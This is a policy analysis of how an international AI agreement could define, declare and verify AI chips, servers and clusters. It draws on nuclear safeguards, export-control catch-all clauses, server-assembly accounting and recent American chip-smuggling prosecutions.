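The Nuclear Suppliers Group revised its trigger list once every two years on average between Revision 2 in 1995 and Revision 14 in 2019. BIS has issued its rules about three times as often. The changes differ more in kind than in frequency. The group mainly clarified wording or added equipment that had existed for decades, such as heat exchangers and valves.

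They did raise one limit that resembles a performance threshold, the maximum diameter of centrifuge rotors, from 400 to 650 millimetres. The old figure had lasted at least 18 years, and the new one is only about 1.6 times as large. Nvidia's flagship chips have been improving by that factor in less than a year.

Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari (2026) similarly compare AI with chemical weapons in *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?* Inspectors can still largely use chemical weapons procedures from 1997 because the weapons have not fundamentally changed, while AI capabilities change every six to 24 months. They conclude that inspection procedures for AI would need continuous revision.

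Regular reviews would help only if they were frequent. The Nuclear Suppliers Group's 2016 guidelines commit its members to reviewing their arrangements for enrichment exports every five years, to keep up with technology and commercial practice. In five years, chips that double in speed every two years become 5.7 times as fast, and chips that double every 15 months become 16 times as fast. With yearly reviews, they would become 1.4 and 1.7 times as fast between reviews.

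The procedure for amending the Additional Protocol's annexes would be too slow to keep up with AI chips, even if states were willing to use it. The four-month wait after the Board's decision is already longer than Nvidia took to offer the A800.

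## Closed lists and catch-all clauses

Chip thresholds go out of date faster than a treaty body is likely to revise them. The drafters of an AI declaration might therefore add a catch-all clause, which covers unlisted items based on their intended use or function. Export-control officials already rely on such clauses, but a company applying for an export licence needs to find out much less than a government that must report on its whole country.

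### Four ways to draw the boundary

The simplest kind of list names products. When the American chip rules changed in October 2023, Nvidia issued a notice about which of its chips would need a licence. The notice, quoted in TweakTown's *US restricting sales of NVIDIA's flagship GeForce RTX 4090 into China*, named seven chips, from the A100 to the RTX 4090 gaming card, after the words "including but not limited to". Names are easy to check, but a company can release a new chip under a new name, so the notice also covered future Nvidia chips above the numerical limits. American officials did much the same in a 2025 warning about Chinese chips. According to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule*, they named Huawei's Ascend 910B, 910C and 910D and then added a class defined by the export-control entry for AI chips.

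A numerical limit can define what must be declared without naming each item. Under the Additional Protocol, for example, a state must declare each place that holds uranium not yet pure enough for fuel "in quantities exceeding ten metric tons".

A purpose test depends on what someone made the item for. The best-known is the Non-Proliferation Treaty's "especially designed or prepared". Suppliers still add tests of this kind. According to a Zangger Committee paper in the *NPT Briefing Book 2026* (2026), the committee clarified in 2020 that graphite not intended for reactors is exempt, and in November 2025 that its controls cover heavy water and deuterium only if they are for reactor use.

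A catch-all clause covers items that are not on the list. The Nuclear Suppliers Group's dual-use guidelines, in the IAEA's *Communication Received from the Permanent Mission of Kazakhstan* (2019), ask governments to require a licence for unlisted items that "are or may be intended, in their entirety or in part", for a nuclear explosive activity.

### What an exporter has to know

The suppliers' catch-all is narrower than their rule for listed goods. Governments should also keep listed goods out of enrichment plants and other fuel-cycle plants outside safeguards, which the catch-all does not cover in its own right. If a company wanted to sell unlisted valves to a secret centrifuge plant, an official without evidence of a bomb project would have to argue that the plant was itself a step towards a bomb to apply the catch-all. The guidelines let each government decide what a seller must know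 or suspect before it needs a licence. They encourage but do not require governments to tell each other about catch-all refusals.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2021/821* (2021) is more precise. Article 4 covers unlisted goods for nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, for missiles that could deliver them, and for some military uses. An exporter needs a licence if the authorities have informed it that the goods are or may be for such a use. If the exporter learns of the use on its own, it must notify the authorities, who decide whether to require a licence. If it merely has grounds to suspect the use, it needs a licence only if its country's national law requires one, so two companies in different member states could suspect the same buyer and have different duties.

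Article 5, on surveillance technology, adds a way to turn individual decisions into something like a list. When all member states agree that a type of transaction should need a licence, the European Commission publishes the items concerned. The member states review the published items at least once a year.

The main American catch-all for computing concerns supercomputers. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *“Supercomputer,” “advanced-node integrated circuits,” and semiconductor manufacturing equipment end use controls*, in its version of February 2025, requires a licence to export many ordinary chips and computers if the exporter has "knowledge" that they will go into a supercomputer in China or another country under an American arms embargo. The regulations define a supercomputer as a system that can perform at least 100 quadrillion 64-bit operations a second, or 200 quadrillion at 32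 bits, within 41,600 cubic feet, roughly the volume of a hall 20 metres square and 3 metres high. By Nvidia's figures, about 1,500 H100s would be enough.

"Knowledge" here includes awareness that something is highly probable, and a company can't escape the rule by avoiding the facts. Ignorance is enough to require a licence in one case, when an exporter sends certain chip-making equipment to a Chinese chip factory without knowing whether the factory makes advanced chips.

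The bureau can also notify a company directly that a particular sale needs a licence because of "an unacceptable risk" of a prohibited use. Export lawyers call this an "is informed" letter. If officials give the notice orally, they must confirm it in writing within two working days. A company that hasn't received a letter must still comply with the general rule.

In April 2025 the government used such a notice, under a catch-all, to control Nvidia's H20 by name. Nvidia told investors that the government was concerned about the chip's use in a Chinese supercomputer. The notice also covered any other chip that matched the H20's memory bandwidth, its interconnect bandwidth, or a combination of the two, which would probably include its successors.

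| Clause | Who must know | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear Suppliers Group, unlisted items | Each government decides | Licence needed |
| EU Article 4, exporter informed | The authorities, who tell the exporter | Licence needed |
| EU Article 4, exporter aware | The exporter | Exporter notifies, authorities decide |
| EU Article 4, exporter suspicious | The exporter | Licence needed if national law says so |
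| US supercomputer rule | The exporter | Licence needed |
| US "is informed" letter | The government, which tells the exporter | Licence needed |

A seller of chips for AI training is further from the use that triggers the catch-all clause. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Policy Statement on Controls that May Apply to Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) warns that sales of advanced chips to a cloud company may need a licence if the company will train models for Chinese customers. But the catch-all applies only if the seller also knows that the model will be used for weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence. For the clause to apply, the seller must therefore know about its customer's customer and about a model that may not exist yet.

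Sellers can rarely know this directly, so the Bureau of Industry and Security gives them warning signs to look for, such as a cloud provider that can't confirm that its users are headquartered outside China. Cloud companies also have to do some of this checking. In November 2026, Nvidia warned its customers that a new rule could expose them to lawsuits for serving Chinese clients (Morales 2026, *Nvidia warns customers of new US rule*).

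### Chips "designed or marketed" for data centers

The American rules also contain a purpose test for chips, which is the closest AI counterpart to "especially designed or prepared". According to Fenwick's *BIS Publishes New FAQs Related to Updated Advanced Computing/Supercomputing Rules*, a chip in the upper performance tier can't use the simpler notification procedure if its maker designed or marketed it for data centers. Below a TPP of 4,800, a chip that was neither designed nor marketed for data centers is exempt altogether.

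The RTX 4090 D, a gaming card that Nvidia slowed down for China, depends on this exemption. Tom's Hardware's *'Clarified' US sanctions do not impact Nvidia RTX 4090D 'Dragon'* gives its TPP as 4,707. Its processor has an area of about 609 square millimetres, so its performance density is about 7.7, well above the upper-tier limit of 5.92. The same card sold for data centers would be in the upper tier.

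Nvidia's L40 uses the same processor design but is sold for data centers. It is one of the seven chips in Nvidia's notice, although its TPP is only about 2,900. The L40 is controlled and the faster card is exempt because Nvidia markets them for different uses.

A chip's performance can also change after it is sold. Nvidia never fully locked the RTX 4090 D, so owners could overclock it to match the original RTX 4090.

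Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs) for “Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Items”* (2023), an exporter's notification must include evidence of the chip's purpose, in the form of a data sheet or other document showing how the maker designed and marketed it. The bureau declined to publish a list of eligible chips because its answer also depends on the buyer, the use and the quantity. An approval is valid only for the company that applied. Two companies could therefore get different answers about the same chip. That would not work in a declaration, because every government has to classify the chip in the same way.

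A brochure also describes the buyers a company has in mind, who may differ from the actual buyers. Tom's Hardware's *China’s tech giants drop $35 billion on export-compliant Nvidia RTX Pro 5500*, citing Reuters, reports that ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent, which all run large data centers, ordered more than three million of these workstation cards in 2026, far more than Nvidia planned to make. If a declaration excluded chips because they were marketed for workstations, it could leave out a large amount of hardware that cloud companies use for AI.

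### From one buyer to a whole economy

An exporter with an order knows the product and the buyer, and can ask what the product is for before shipping it. A government preparing a declaration has no order to start from. To apply a clause on "any other hardware intended for large-scale AI", officials would have to find every company that designs, assembles or runs unlisted computers and ask each about its plans. A chip that a company designs for its own use and never exports might not appear in any licence file.

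It is also unclear what the government should have to know. If a treaty required it to declare only the hardware it knew about, the government would have a reason not to ask companies what they had. But if the treaty required it to declare everything, the government would be in breach whenever a company hid a computer from it.

Under the Additional Protocol, a state must declare nuclear fuel-cycle research that it funds, authorises or controls. For private research, it need only make "every reasonable effort" to provide the information, and only if the work relates to enrichment, reprocessing or certain nuclear waste. An AI treaty could apply the "every reasonable effort" standard to unlisted hardware. This would be fairer to governments than a strict duty, but inspectors would find it hard to prove that officials had not tried hard enough.

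Under either kind of rule, international inspectors have a harder time proving a violation than American officials, who can demand a company's records and take it to court. Inspectors usually depend on the state they are inspecting for access, and have to persuade other governments that it left something out. With a numerical list, they can show that a chip is faster than the limit and missing from the declaration. With a catch-all based on use, they must also show what the chip was for, and perhaps what the government knew. American agencies disagreed about what Iraq's tubes were for.

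### The protocol's duties to answer

The Additional Protocol has no catch-all for unlisted equipment, but the IAEA can ask about things the lists do not cover. Article 2.b.(ii) lets it identify a place outside a nuclear site that it "considers might be functionally related" to activities on the site. The state must then make every reasonable effort to describe what happens there and say who does it.

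Suppose inspectors notice a workshop across the road from a declared enrichment plant, and lorries travel between the two every day. The workshop makes bellows, so it isn't an Annex I location. The IAEA can still ask about it without first proving a connection to the plant. If the answer leaves a question unresolved, the agency can request access to the workshop, as it can for an Annex I factory.

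Under this clause, the agency finds the place and the state only has to explain it, whereas a catch-all would require the state to find it. But the clause applies only to places that might be connected with a nuclear site, so it would not help with an isolated workshop that supplied a secret plant. At such a workshop, the protocol instead lets the agency take environmental samples, which it can do at any location it specifies. Computing has no equivalent, because chips leave no particles to collect.

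Article 2.c requires a state to amplify or clarify, on request, "any information it has provided" under the article, where relevant to safeguards. The IAEA can use this clause to ask what "medium-scale production" means in a declaration of a rotor-tube factory. Read literally, the clause does not cover a factory that the state never mentioned. The agency can still question whether the declaration is complete, but it needs another source of information to know there is something to ask about.

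### Certainty and coverage

The case for a closed list is that companies and governments know what they have to report. In 2023 the Bureau of Industry and Security summarised comments on the first American chip rule. One commenter complained that only a small group of specialists could understand the rule, and that others would break it unknowingly or "over-comply". The bureau disagreed but simplified the text. A catch-all would make this problem worse, because a company couldn't tell from a data sheet whether it had to report a product.

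A closed list also treats states more equally. Under a catch-all, a government that questions its companies carefully will declare more hardware than one that does not, and may appear to have a larger AI programme. Governments would also fear that inspectors would use a vague clause to demand information about any computer that interested them.

On the other hand, a company can use a closed list to work out what to build if it wants to avoid a report. A clause covering anything with the same function as a listed item would have applied to Nvidia's A800 at once, instead of a year later. It would also have alerted the people who maintain the list to the new design, as the EU's article on surveillance technology is meant to do.

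Over-reporting in a declaration does little harm. It is a bigger problem if breaches are hard to prove, because a declaration is of little use if nobody can show that it is incomplete. This favours clauses based on what hardware can do, which inspectors can measure, over those based on its owner's intentions.

### One unlisted accelerator under each rule

Suppose a cloud company designs an accelerator for its own data centers and never sells it. The chip does 290 trillion 8-bit operations a second, so its TPP is 290 × 8 = 2,320. Its area is 800 square millimetres, which gives a performance density of 2.9. Like the H20, it is just below both tiers of the American thresholds. The company links 20,000 of these chips in one building. Their combined TPP is 46.4 million, equal to that of about 2,900 H100s.

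Suppose too that a treaty combines three duties. States must declare every chip with a TPP of 4,800 or more. They must also declare any other group of linked processors, whatever their design or use, if the combined TPP exceeds 16 million, roughly the total for 1,000 H100s. They must answer, within 60 days, questions about any place the inspectorate identifies. The table applies these duties and the alternatives to the company's chip.

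| Rule | Does it cover the chip? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| List of product names | No | The company has never announced the chip |
| TPP of 4,800 or more | No | Its TPP is 2,320 |
| Designed or marketed for data centers | Yes | The company designed it for its own data centers |
| Any hardware known to be for large-scale AI | Perhaps | It depends on what officials have found out |
| Linked processors above 16 million TPP | Yes | The building has 46.4 million |
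| Duty to answer questions | After a request | The inspectorate must first find the building |

The purpose test gives the right answer, but there is no brochure to prove it, and the design documents belong to the company. The American definition of a supercomputer could miss the cluster altogether if the chips work only with 8-bit and 16-bit numbers, because the definition adds up speed at 32 or 64 bits. A functional clause can therefore go out of date too, if its drafters choose a measure that doesn't apply to later machines.

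Suppose the government leaves the building out of its declaration. If each chip uses 600 watts, including its share of the cooling, the building needs about 12 megawatts, which might be enough for analysts to notice it in satellite images. The inspectorate asks what the building is. If the government doesn't reply within 60 days, it has clearly broken the treaty, and nobody has to prove anything about the chips. If it replies that the computers recommend videos, it still has to declare the building, because the functional clause applies regardless of use. If it claims that there are only 5,000 chips, with a combined TPP of 11.6 million, the inspectors will have to count them on site. They will also need to test a sample or see the design documents, because the company hasn't published the chip's speed.

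The inspectorate might learn of the chip earlier if the treaty also borrowed a presumption from the Bureau of Industry and Security's rules for chip factories. The Bureau presumes that an advanced chip is in the upper tier unless someone shows otherwise. If factories had to report on that basis, the cloud company would have to document its chip's speed to keep the chip off the list. The document would reveal that the chip existed, even though its speed was below the limit.

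The functional clause would cover some ordinary data centers. By Intel's figures, a 56-core server processor from 2023 can have a TPP of about 1,800 when it runs AI software, so about 9,000 of them on one network would have a combined TPP above 16 million. A government would have to declare a large hall of web servers, which is probably an acceptable nuisance.

A more serious weakness is that the company could put 5,000 chips in each of four buildings, and none would reach the limit. Under the protocol's rule for uranium, a state doesn't have to list each place that holds between one and ten metric tons, but if together they hold more than ten, it must declare the total. With a similar rule for computing, the government would have to report the combined 46.4 million, but not where the four buildings are.

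## Declaring the assembly of AI boards and servers

An accelerator that a cloud company designs for itself can be missing from a list of product names, but its chips still have to be built into servers. An AI treaty could require states to declare the factories that do this, as the Additional Protocol does for the nuclear manufacturing activities listed in Annex I. No treaty requires this today, though MIRI's draft treaty would require assembly to be monitored.

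### From packaged chip to working rack

An accelerator leaves the packaging plant as a sealed unit with its memory inside, and a factory then mounts it on a circuit board. In a typical eight-chip server, all eight accelerators sit on one large board, which the server maker often receives fully assembled. Nvidia's 72-GPU racks instead hold 18 trays, shallow drawers that each contain four GPUs and some ordinary processors.

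The industry numbers the stages of server manufacturing from 1 to 12. GIGABYTE's *Server Manufacturing Levels*, a glossary page from a Taiwanese server maker, describes the four levels that buyers mention most:

| Level | What leaves the factory | What the factory adds | Typical tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| L6 | A bare server | Chassis, motherboard, power supply, cooling parts | Vary by maker |
| L10 | A complete server | Processors, accelerators, memory, storage, network cards | Starting up, firmware versions, hours under heavy load |
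| L11 | A complete rack | Several servers, switches, power distribution, cabling, sometimes liquid cooling | Heat, power, coolant flow and pressure |
| L12 | Several racks that work as a cluster | Links between racks, management software | Network speed, communication between GPUs, long runs |

Accelerators are usually installed between L6 and L10. *Integration & Infrastructure Services*, the American integrator Exxact's description of its own work, puts them at L8 and L9, after the ordinary processors and memory, and leaves L10 for testing. GIGABYTE warns that manufacturers define the intermediate levels differently. A treaty should therefore refer to installing accelerators rather than to a level number. An entry for "L6 assembly" would cover many factories that never handle an accelerator.

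The same chip may also pass through a board factory, a server factory and a rack factory. If all three reported it as production, it would appear in the totals three times.

### The companies and their plants

Most large assemblers are original design manufacturers, companies that design and build servers which others sell or use under their own names. Systems integrators mostly buy a ready-made chassis and motherboard and add the rest. AMAX's *Server Manufacturing Levels Defined* says that people in the industry are often confused about the line between the two, and AMAX itself does some of both. If an entry covered only "manufacturers", integrators could argue that it didn't apply to them.

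The table gives the main countries where each company builds servers. It does not list every plant.

| Company | Countries with server plants |
|---|---|
| Foxconn | Taiwan, China, Mexico, United States |
| Quanta | Taiwan, China, Thailand, Germany, United States |
| Wistron | Taiwan, Mexico, United States |
| Wiwynn, a Wistron subsidiary | Taiwan, Malaysia, Mexico |
| Inventec | Taiwan, China, Mexico, Czech Republic |
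| Supermicro | United States, Taiwan, Netherlands |
| Inspur, xFusion and other Chinese firms | Mainly China |

These locations change quickly. *Taiwan’s Foxconn bullish on outlook but warns about supply chain tightness* (The Straits Times, November 2026) reported that Foxconn was building factories in Mexico and Texas to make AI servers for Nvidia, and expected "high double digit growth" in AI rack shipments.

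Foxconn is the largest contract electronics maker in the world. Morningstar's *Foxconn Maintains Strong Earnings Growth on Resilient AI, Tech Hardware Demand* (2026) gives its revenue for the third quarter of 2026 as NT$3.016 trillion, or roughly $92 billion. According to EconoTimes' *Hon Hai Posts Record Quarterly Profit as Cloud and Networking Lead Sales* (2026), 54 percent of that came from cloud and networking products. That is about $50 billion, but it includes ordinary servers and network equipment. *Foxconn targets 50% control of global AI server market* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that the company hopes to build half of the world's AI servers within a few years, so its present share must be lower.

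Comparable current figures for Quanta, Wistron, Wiwynn and Inventec are hard to find. Leansupplai's *Server hardware sourcing in 2026*, a trade blog, ranks Quanta first and Wiwynn second among the manufacturers that supply the biggest cloud companies. The Machine Behind AI's *Chapter 19*, an anonymous industry guide, says that design manufacturers selling directly to their customers had 59.4 percent of the server market by value in the third quarter of 2025, or $66.8 billion. Neither source is strong, but if the second figure is even roughly right, most server spending goes to companies whose names do not appear on the machines.

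### Why assembly is a good place to count

Assembly is an activity carried out at a particular address, which is the form Annex I already uses. A dozen or so companies do most of it, so a government with a large assembly industry could cover most of the industry's output by dealing with only a few firms.

These firms also keep detailed records for their own reasons. Equus, an American integrator, says its ordinary steps include managing inventory, giving each unit a serial number, and testing to the customer's acceptance criteria. At L10, a factory starts each server and checks that it detects every component. The resulting record can link the server's serial number to those of the accelerators inside, and shipping papers link the server to a delivery address.

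A chip factory can't report which server a chip will go into or where that server will be used, because it doesn't know. A data center operator could report both but has more reason to hide them. The assembler comes between them in the supply chain and usually has no stake in what the customer does with the machines.

An assembler also handles accelerators that are not for sale. The cloud company with 20,000 unannounced chips in the earlier example would probably hire a design manufacturer to build its servers. If that manufacturer had to report every accelerator it installed, whatever the brand, and the definition of an accelerator covered these chips, the chips would appear in its reports before anyone noticed the building.

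### What makes it difficult

A board from Taiwan can go into a server in Mexico, and that server can go into a rack in Texas. Three governments would each report part of the work, and if one of them stayed outside the treaty, the other two could only report what they sent to it or received from it. The Additional Protocol has the same problem with parts that cross borders. The problem is worse for servers because an assembler can move production between its own plants in different countries without selling anything.

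A cloud company often buys the accelerators itself and consigns them to the assembler, which installs them for a fee and never owns them. Equus, for example, builds servers with components that customers supply. The assembler's purchase records then don't include the accelerators, and its revenue can be small relative to the value of what it ships. A declaration therefore has to cover what physically arrives at the plant, whoever paid for it.

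Assemblers would object most to revealing their customers' plans. A quarterly count of the servers a plant built for one cloud company would show rivals how fast that company was expanding. Wiwynn offers large cloud companies custom work from L10 to L12 (*Rack Integration*), so a single plant's total might come almost entirely from one customer. The inspectorate could let the government replace customers' names with codes and keep the key, which inspectors would see only if a question arose. Delaying reports by a few months would also help, because old figures are less useful to competitors.

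Repairs cause a more mundane but probably more frequent problem. When accelerators fail, customers send boards or whole servers back. The factory may repair the board, replace one chip, reuse the others in a different server or scrap everything. If it counts the repaired servers going out but not the broken ones coming in, it will seem to have shipped more accelerators than it received, and this surplus could hide a real shortage in its records.

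Cloud companies that design their own servers are less of a problem if the entry is defined by the assembly work rather than the brand. Final assembly at the data center is harder to cover. MiTAC sells its work at either L9 or L12. A customer that takes delivery at L9 still needs the servers finished, and this may happen inside its own data center, which few people would think of as a factory.

### A possible entry

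An entry for AI assembly could read as follows. The wording and the threshold are only an illustration.

> The installation of accelerators on boards, on trays or in servers, at any location that installs more than 1,000 accelerators in a calendar year, regardless of who owns them. "Accelerator" is defined in the hardware list. "Installation" includes work at a data center but not replacing a failed accelerator there.

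For each location, the government would report every quarter:

- accelerators received, by model, and the location that sent them
- accelerators shipped, by model, with the number of servers and the country of delivery
- accelerators in stock at the start and end of the quarter
- accelerators scrapped
- accelerators returned to suppliers, and those that customers sent back

The company would keep the serial numbers, test records and delivery addresses for inspectors to examine if the totals did not match. To avoid counting chips three times, a board factory would report its boards as shipments to a server factory, and only the plant that completed the servers would report them as finished.

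The threshold of 1,000 accelerators, which would fill about 125 ordinary servers, exempts university laboratories and small computer shops. Quarterly reports would matter more for server assembly than for rotor tubes, because a large new server plant could supply several of the biggest clusters before its first yearly report was due.

The alternative is to borrow the protocol's "description of the scale of operations", the phrase that replaced production figures when several states resisted giving them. An assembler could satisfy it with very little information, and even an exact number of racks would not show an analyst how many GPUs they held. Supermicro's *Rack Integration* page, for example, advertises a worldwide capacity of 5,000 racks a month. In a cluster design that GIGABYTE sells, eight racks hold 256 GPUs, so 5,000 such racks would hold 160,000. With 72 GPUs in each rack they would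 hold 360,000, and racks for ordinary business servers would hold none.

A vague description protects customers, places almost no burden on the company, and produces few false alarms because there are no totals to compare. Inspectors would also learn which plants exist, which is most of what Annex I provides for rotor tubes. But nobody could use the description to find missing chips. Reporting in broad bands, such as 90,000 to 100,000 accelerators, would be a compromise, although it would conceal any discrepancy smaller than the band.

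### Balancing the books of one plant

All the numbers in this example are invented. Suppose a server plant opens on 1 January with no stock. Over the year, its records should satisfy a simple equation:

chips received = chips shipped in servers + stock + scrap + returns to suppliers

The plant's government declares these figures:

| Accelerators | Number |
|---|---|
| Received | 100,000 |
| Shipped, in 11,000 servers with eight each | 88,000 |
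| In stock on 31 December | 9,000 |
| Scrapped | 500 |
| Returned to suppliers | 1,500 |
| Total accounted for | 99,000 |
| Gap | 1,000 |

The inspectorate asks about the missing 1,000 accelerators. The company replies that it sent 760 to customers as spare parts, not in servers, and that the other 240 were in 30 servers it shipped on 31 December but recorded in January. If the shipping papers support this, the gap is explained and nobody did anything wrong. If they don't, 1,000 accelerators, enough for 125 servers, remain unaccounted for. They might be in a competitor's warehouse, a skip or an undeclared cluster, so the gap alone doesn't prove that anyone diverted chips.

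Nuclear inspectors work with similar balances. At a plant that processes uranium as powder or liquid, small differences are unavoidable, because every measurement has some error and material sticks to the pipes. Accelerators are separate objects, so the difference should always be zero, and any other result means a mistake in the records or a missing chip. Serial numbers also let the company identify which 1,000 chips are missing, so inspectors can recognise them if they turn up elsewhere.

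The books can balance even if the declaration is false. The equation would still hold if the company had reported 1,000 good chips as scrap, so inspectors would want to examine the remains of a sample of the scrapped chips. It would also hold if the plant had received another 3,000 chips and never recorded them. To find those, the inspectorate would have to compare the plant's receipts with its suppliers' shipments, much as the IAEA matches both ends of a transfer of nuclear material. If the suppliers' governments had declared 103,000 accelerators sent to this plant, the balance would be off by 3,000, in addition to the plant's own gap.

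A plant that was already running when the treaty began would need an opening count, because otherwise its operator could attribute any surplus to old stock. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* similarly suggests first locating chips in general at one point in time, through self-reports with inspections or by monitoring chip factories, and then making sure they remain monitored.

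The larger the plant, the more accelerators could go missing without the counts showing it. If honest mistakes affected 0.5% of receipts, a plant that handled a million accelerators a year would have 5,000 in doubt. Balancing totals could not enforce a limit as low as the 16 H100-equivalents in MIRI's draft treaty, though checking individual serial numbers might.

### Two American cases

In March 2026, American prosecutors charged three people over servers that allegedly reached China without the required licences. The US Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence* summarises the indictment of Yih-Shyan Liaw, a co-founder of a server manufacturer; Ruei-Tsang Chang, a manager in its Taiwan office; and Ting-Wei Sun, an outside broker. It doesn't name the manufacturer, but Liaw co-founded Supermicro.

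Prosecutors say a company in Southeast Asia bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers in 2024 and 2025 and that false documents presented it as the end user. The manufacturer often assembled the servers in the United States, shipped them to its facilities in Taiwan and delivered them to the buyer from there. At least $510 million worth allegedly went on to China between late April and mid-May 2025. The indictment also accuses the defendants of misleading the manufacturer's compliance staff and American government inspectors about what was in the buyer's warehouse.

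Sun pleaded guilty in October 2026 to four counts, including conspiracy to violate export controls, according to AsiaOne's *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (2026). The case against the other two, Liaw and Chang, is unproved. Liaw has pleaded not guilty and Chang has not appeared in court, according to *Super Micro case ‘fixer’ pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China* (Constantin, 2026). Supermicro is not a defendant and says its current senior leaders did not know of the scheme.

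On this account, the factory's records of chips received and servers shipped would have matched, because the plant installed the chips and sent the servers to a customer that had ordered them. An assembly declaration by the United States or Taiwan would have shown nothing odd. The mismatch was between the servers the buyer was supposed to hold and those it had. An inspector could have used the factory's test records to check for this, by switching on a sample of servers in the warehouse and comparing the serial numbers of the accelerators inside with those the factory had recorded. The buyer's country could also have compared its import records with its records of goods leaving for China.

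In the second case, the authorities arrested Greg Lui, the owner of a Californian technology reseller, in October 2026 on charges of smuggling servers to China, as the US Department of Justice announced in *California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million in Export-Controlled Computer* (2026). No court has yet tested the allegations. Kovar (2026), in *Feds Arrest Solution Provider Owner In Alleged $300M GPU Server Smuggling Scheme*, reports that the servers allegedly went through Malaysia and Singapore in 2023 and 2024, with documents that named permissible users and destinations.

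In one transaction, Lui allegedly ordered 27 servers for about $7.6 million, or roughly $280,000 each, and had them shipped from Los Angeles to Kuala Lumpur. Someone accused of working with Lui later told a Malaysian official that the servers had gone to a buyer based in China, but the American export papers listed a different user. If the two governments had routinely compared their information about each shipment, as the IAEA can for Annex II exports, they could have found the contradiction without inspecting anything.

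Most of the figures in these two cases are in dollars, which are of little use for reconciling declarations. At the price Lui allegedly paid, $510 million would buy about 1,800 servers, but newer models cost more, so the real number could be much lower. AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips fraud* (2026) reports a more precise figure from Singapore, where in November 2026 prosecutors brought 41 charges against a company director over 917 servers. With eight accelerators each, these servers would hold 7,336 accelerators.

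Sellers sometimes stop a sale before anything leaves the factory. In a third American case, prosecutors allege that three people tried to buy servers through Thailand for shipment to China. Help Net Security's *Mission to smuggle $170 million worth of AI tech to China collapsed* says that one order failed because the chip manufacturer could not verify a legitimate end user, and that a later order for 500 servers was not completed either. An inspectorate that received only reports of finished shipments would not have learned of either attempt. The IAEA similarly receives no regular reports of refused licences.

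For sales that do go ahead, *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) suggests adapting the American Blue Lantern programme, which checks exports of defence equipment before licensing, before shipment and after delivery. For servers, the check after delivery would be the most useful, and officials could use the assembler's records to learn which serial numbers to look for. But a reseller that only bought finished servers and shipped them abroad would have nothing to report under an assembly entry, so a treaty would need a separate duty to declare exports or changes of owner.

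## Choosing what to count: chips, servers or clusters

An assembly declaration would count accelerators as they pass through a factory. To cover the accelerators that companies own afterwards, drafters would have to choose what each government counts and the minimum quantity that has to be reported. Annex II sets minimum quantities of this kind for three nuclear goods that companies sell in bulk.

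### How Annex II guards against splitting

The IAEA's model text sets these limits:

- zirconium tubes for reactors: more than 500 kilograms in any 12 months
- deuterium for reactors: more than 200 kilograms of deuterium atoms to any one country in any 12 months
- graphite for reactors: more than 30 metric tons to any one country in any 12 months

Annex II adds up graphite shipments to the same country over any 12-month period, so two shipments of 29 tons within that time exceed the limit. If the limit applied to each shipment separately, an exporter could send 29 tons every month and never report it. Under a calendar-year limit, an exporter could send 29 tons in December and 29 in January without a report. The protocol's rule on uranium exports for non-nuclear purposes also adds up small shipments to the same state, but only "for the year". Annex II doesn't specify whether a government that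 crosses the graphite limit in October must go back and report a shipment from March.

An exporter can still split its sales between countries. If it sends 25 tons of graphite to each of three countries, its government reports nothing. A buyer can also order 29 tons from each of three exporting countries. No government has to report any of those 87 tons, because each counts only its own exports. The zirconium entry doesn't mention recipients, and its limit appears to apply to combined sales to all buyers, which would make splitting sales between countries less useful for avoiding a report.

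The deuterium entry states its limit as a weight of deuterium atoms because companies ship deuterium in several compounds. Heavy water is about one-fifth deuterium by weight, so the limit equals roughly a ton of heavy water. AI declarations would need a similar common unit for chips of different speeds.

### One million accelerators in three units

Suppose a country has one million accelerators. Its government could list each chip, each server or each cluster:

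| | Chips | Servers | Clusters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number to declare | 1,000,000 | 125,000 with eight chips each, or about 13,900 racks of 72 | 10, if each has 100,000 chips |
| Burden | Heavy, unless companies keep the detailed records | Moderate | Light |
| Inspection | Read the serial numbers of a sample | Count machines and look inside a sample | Visit a few sites and trace the links |
| Secrecy | A full list with locations reveals almost everything | A list by site reveals nearly as much | Reveals the size and place of the most important sites |
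| Resistance to splitting | Strong | Moderate | Weak |
| Durability | Good for identity, poor for speed | Poor | Poor unless someone updates the threshold |

To check a list of a million chips, inspectors would need to examine only a small random sample. If a fraction *f* of the listed chips is missing and inspectors pick *n* at random, the chance that they pick no missing chip is about (1 − *f*)^*n*. If 1 percent of the chips, or 10,000, were missing, a sample of 300 would include none of them only about 5 percent of the time. The same sample size would work for ten million chips if the same percentage were missing.

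Inspectors could switch on the servers and read the serial numbers electronically, though they would have to open some in case the operator had altered the software. This method shows when declared chips are missing but can't find chips that were never declared.

Servers are easier to see than chips, but what counts as one server can change. When a company replaces eight-chip servers with 72-chip racks, it has one-ninth as many machines for the same number of chips. Its government could also count each of the 18 trays in a rack as a server. A rule would therefore have to define a server, and new designs would soon make the definition obsolete.

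Declaring clusters involves the fewest companies and focuses on the largest sites, but someone has to decide where one cluster ends and another begins. Two halls on the same campus may share a network, or a company may divide one hall between customers whose machines never exchange data.

Governments could instead declare every data center above a certain size. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* argues against this, partly because some large data centers run classified government networks. The paper cites a 2024 estimate that more than 80 percent of data center electricity went to non-AI work. That share has probably fallen, but such a rule would still cover many data centers without accelerators.

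### Cluster thresholds in American rules

The United States briefly required companies to declare clusters. President Biden's Executive Order 14110, in the Federal Register (2023), made anyone who acquired, developed or possessed a large computing cluster report its location and total computing power. Until the Commerce Department wrote its own definition, the duty applied to a cluster that met three conditions:

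- its machines were in a single data center
- network links of over 100 gigabits a second joined them, directly or through other machines
- it could theoretically perform 10²⁰ operations a second for training AI

An H100 performs about 990 trillion 16-bit operations a second without sparsity, so it takes about 101,000 H100s to reach the threshold of 10²⁰ operations a second. The chip is twice as fast at 8 bits, so about 50,500 are enough. The order accepted "integer or floating-point operations" and did not specify a bit length. A company with 70,000 H100s in one data center could therefore have been above or below the threshold, depending on whether it used the 8-bit or 16-bit speed from Nvidia's data sheet.

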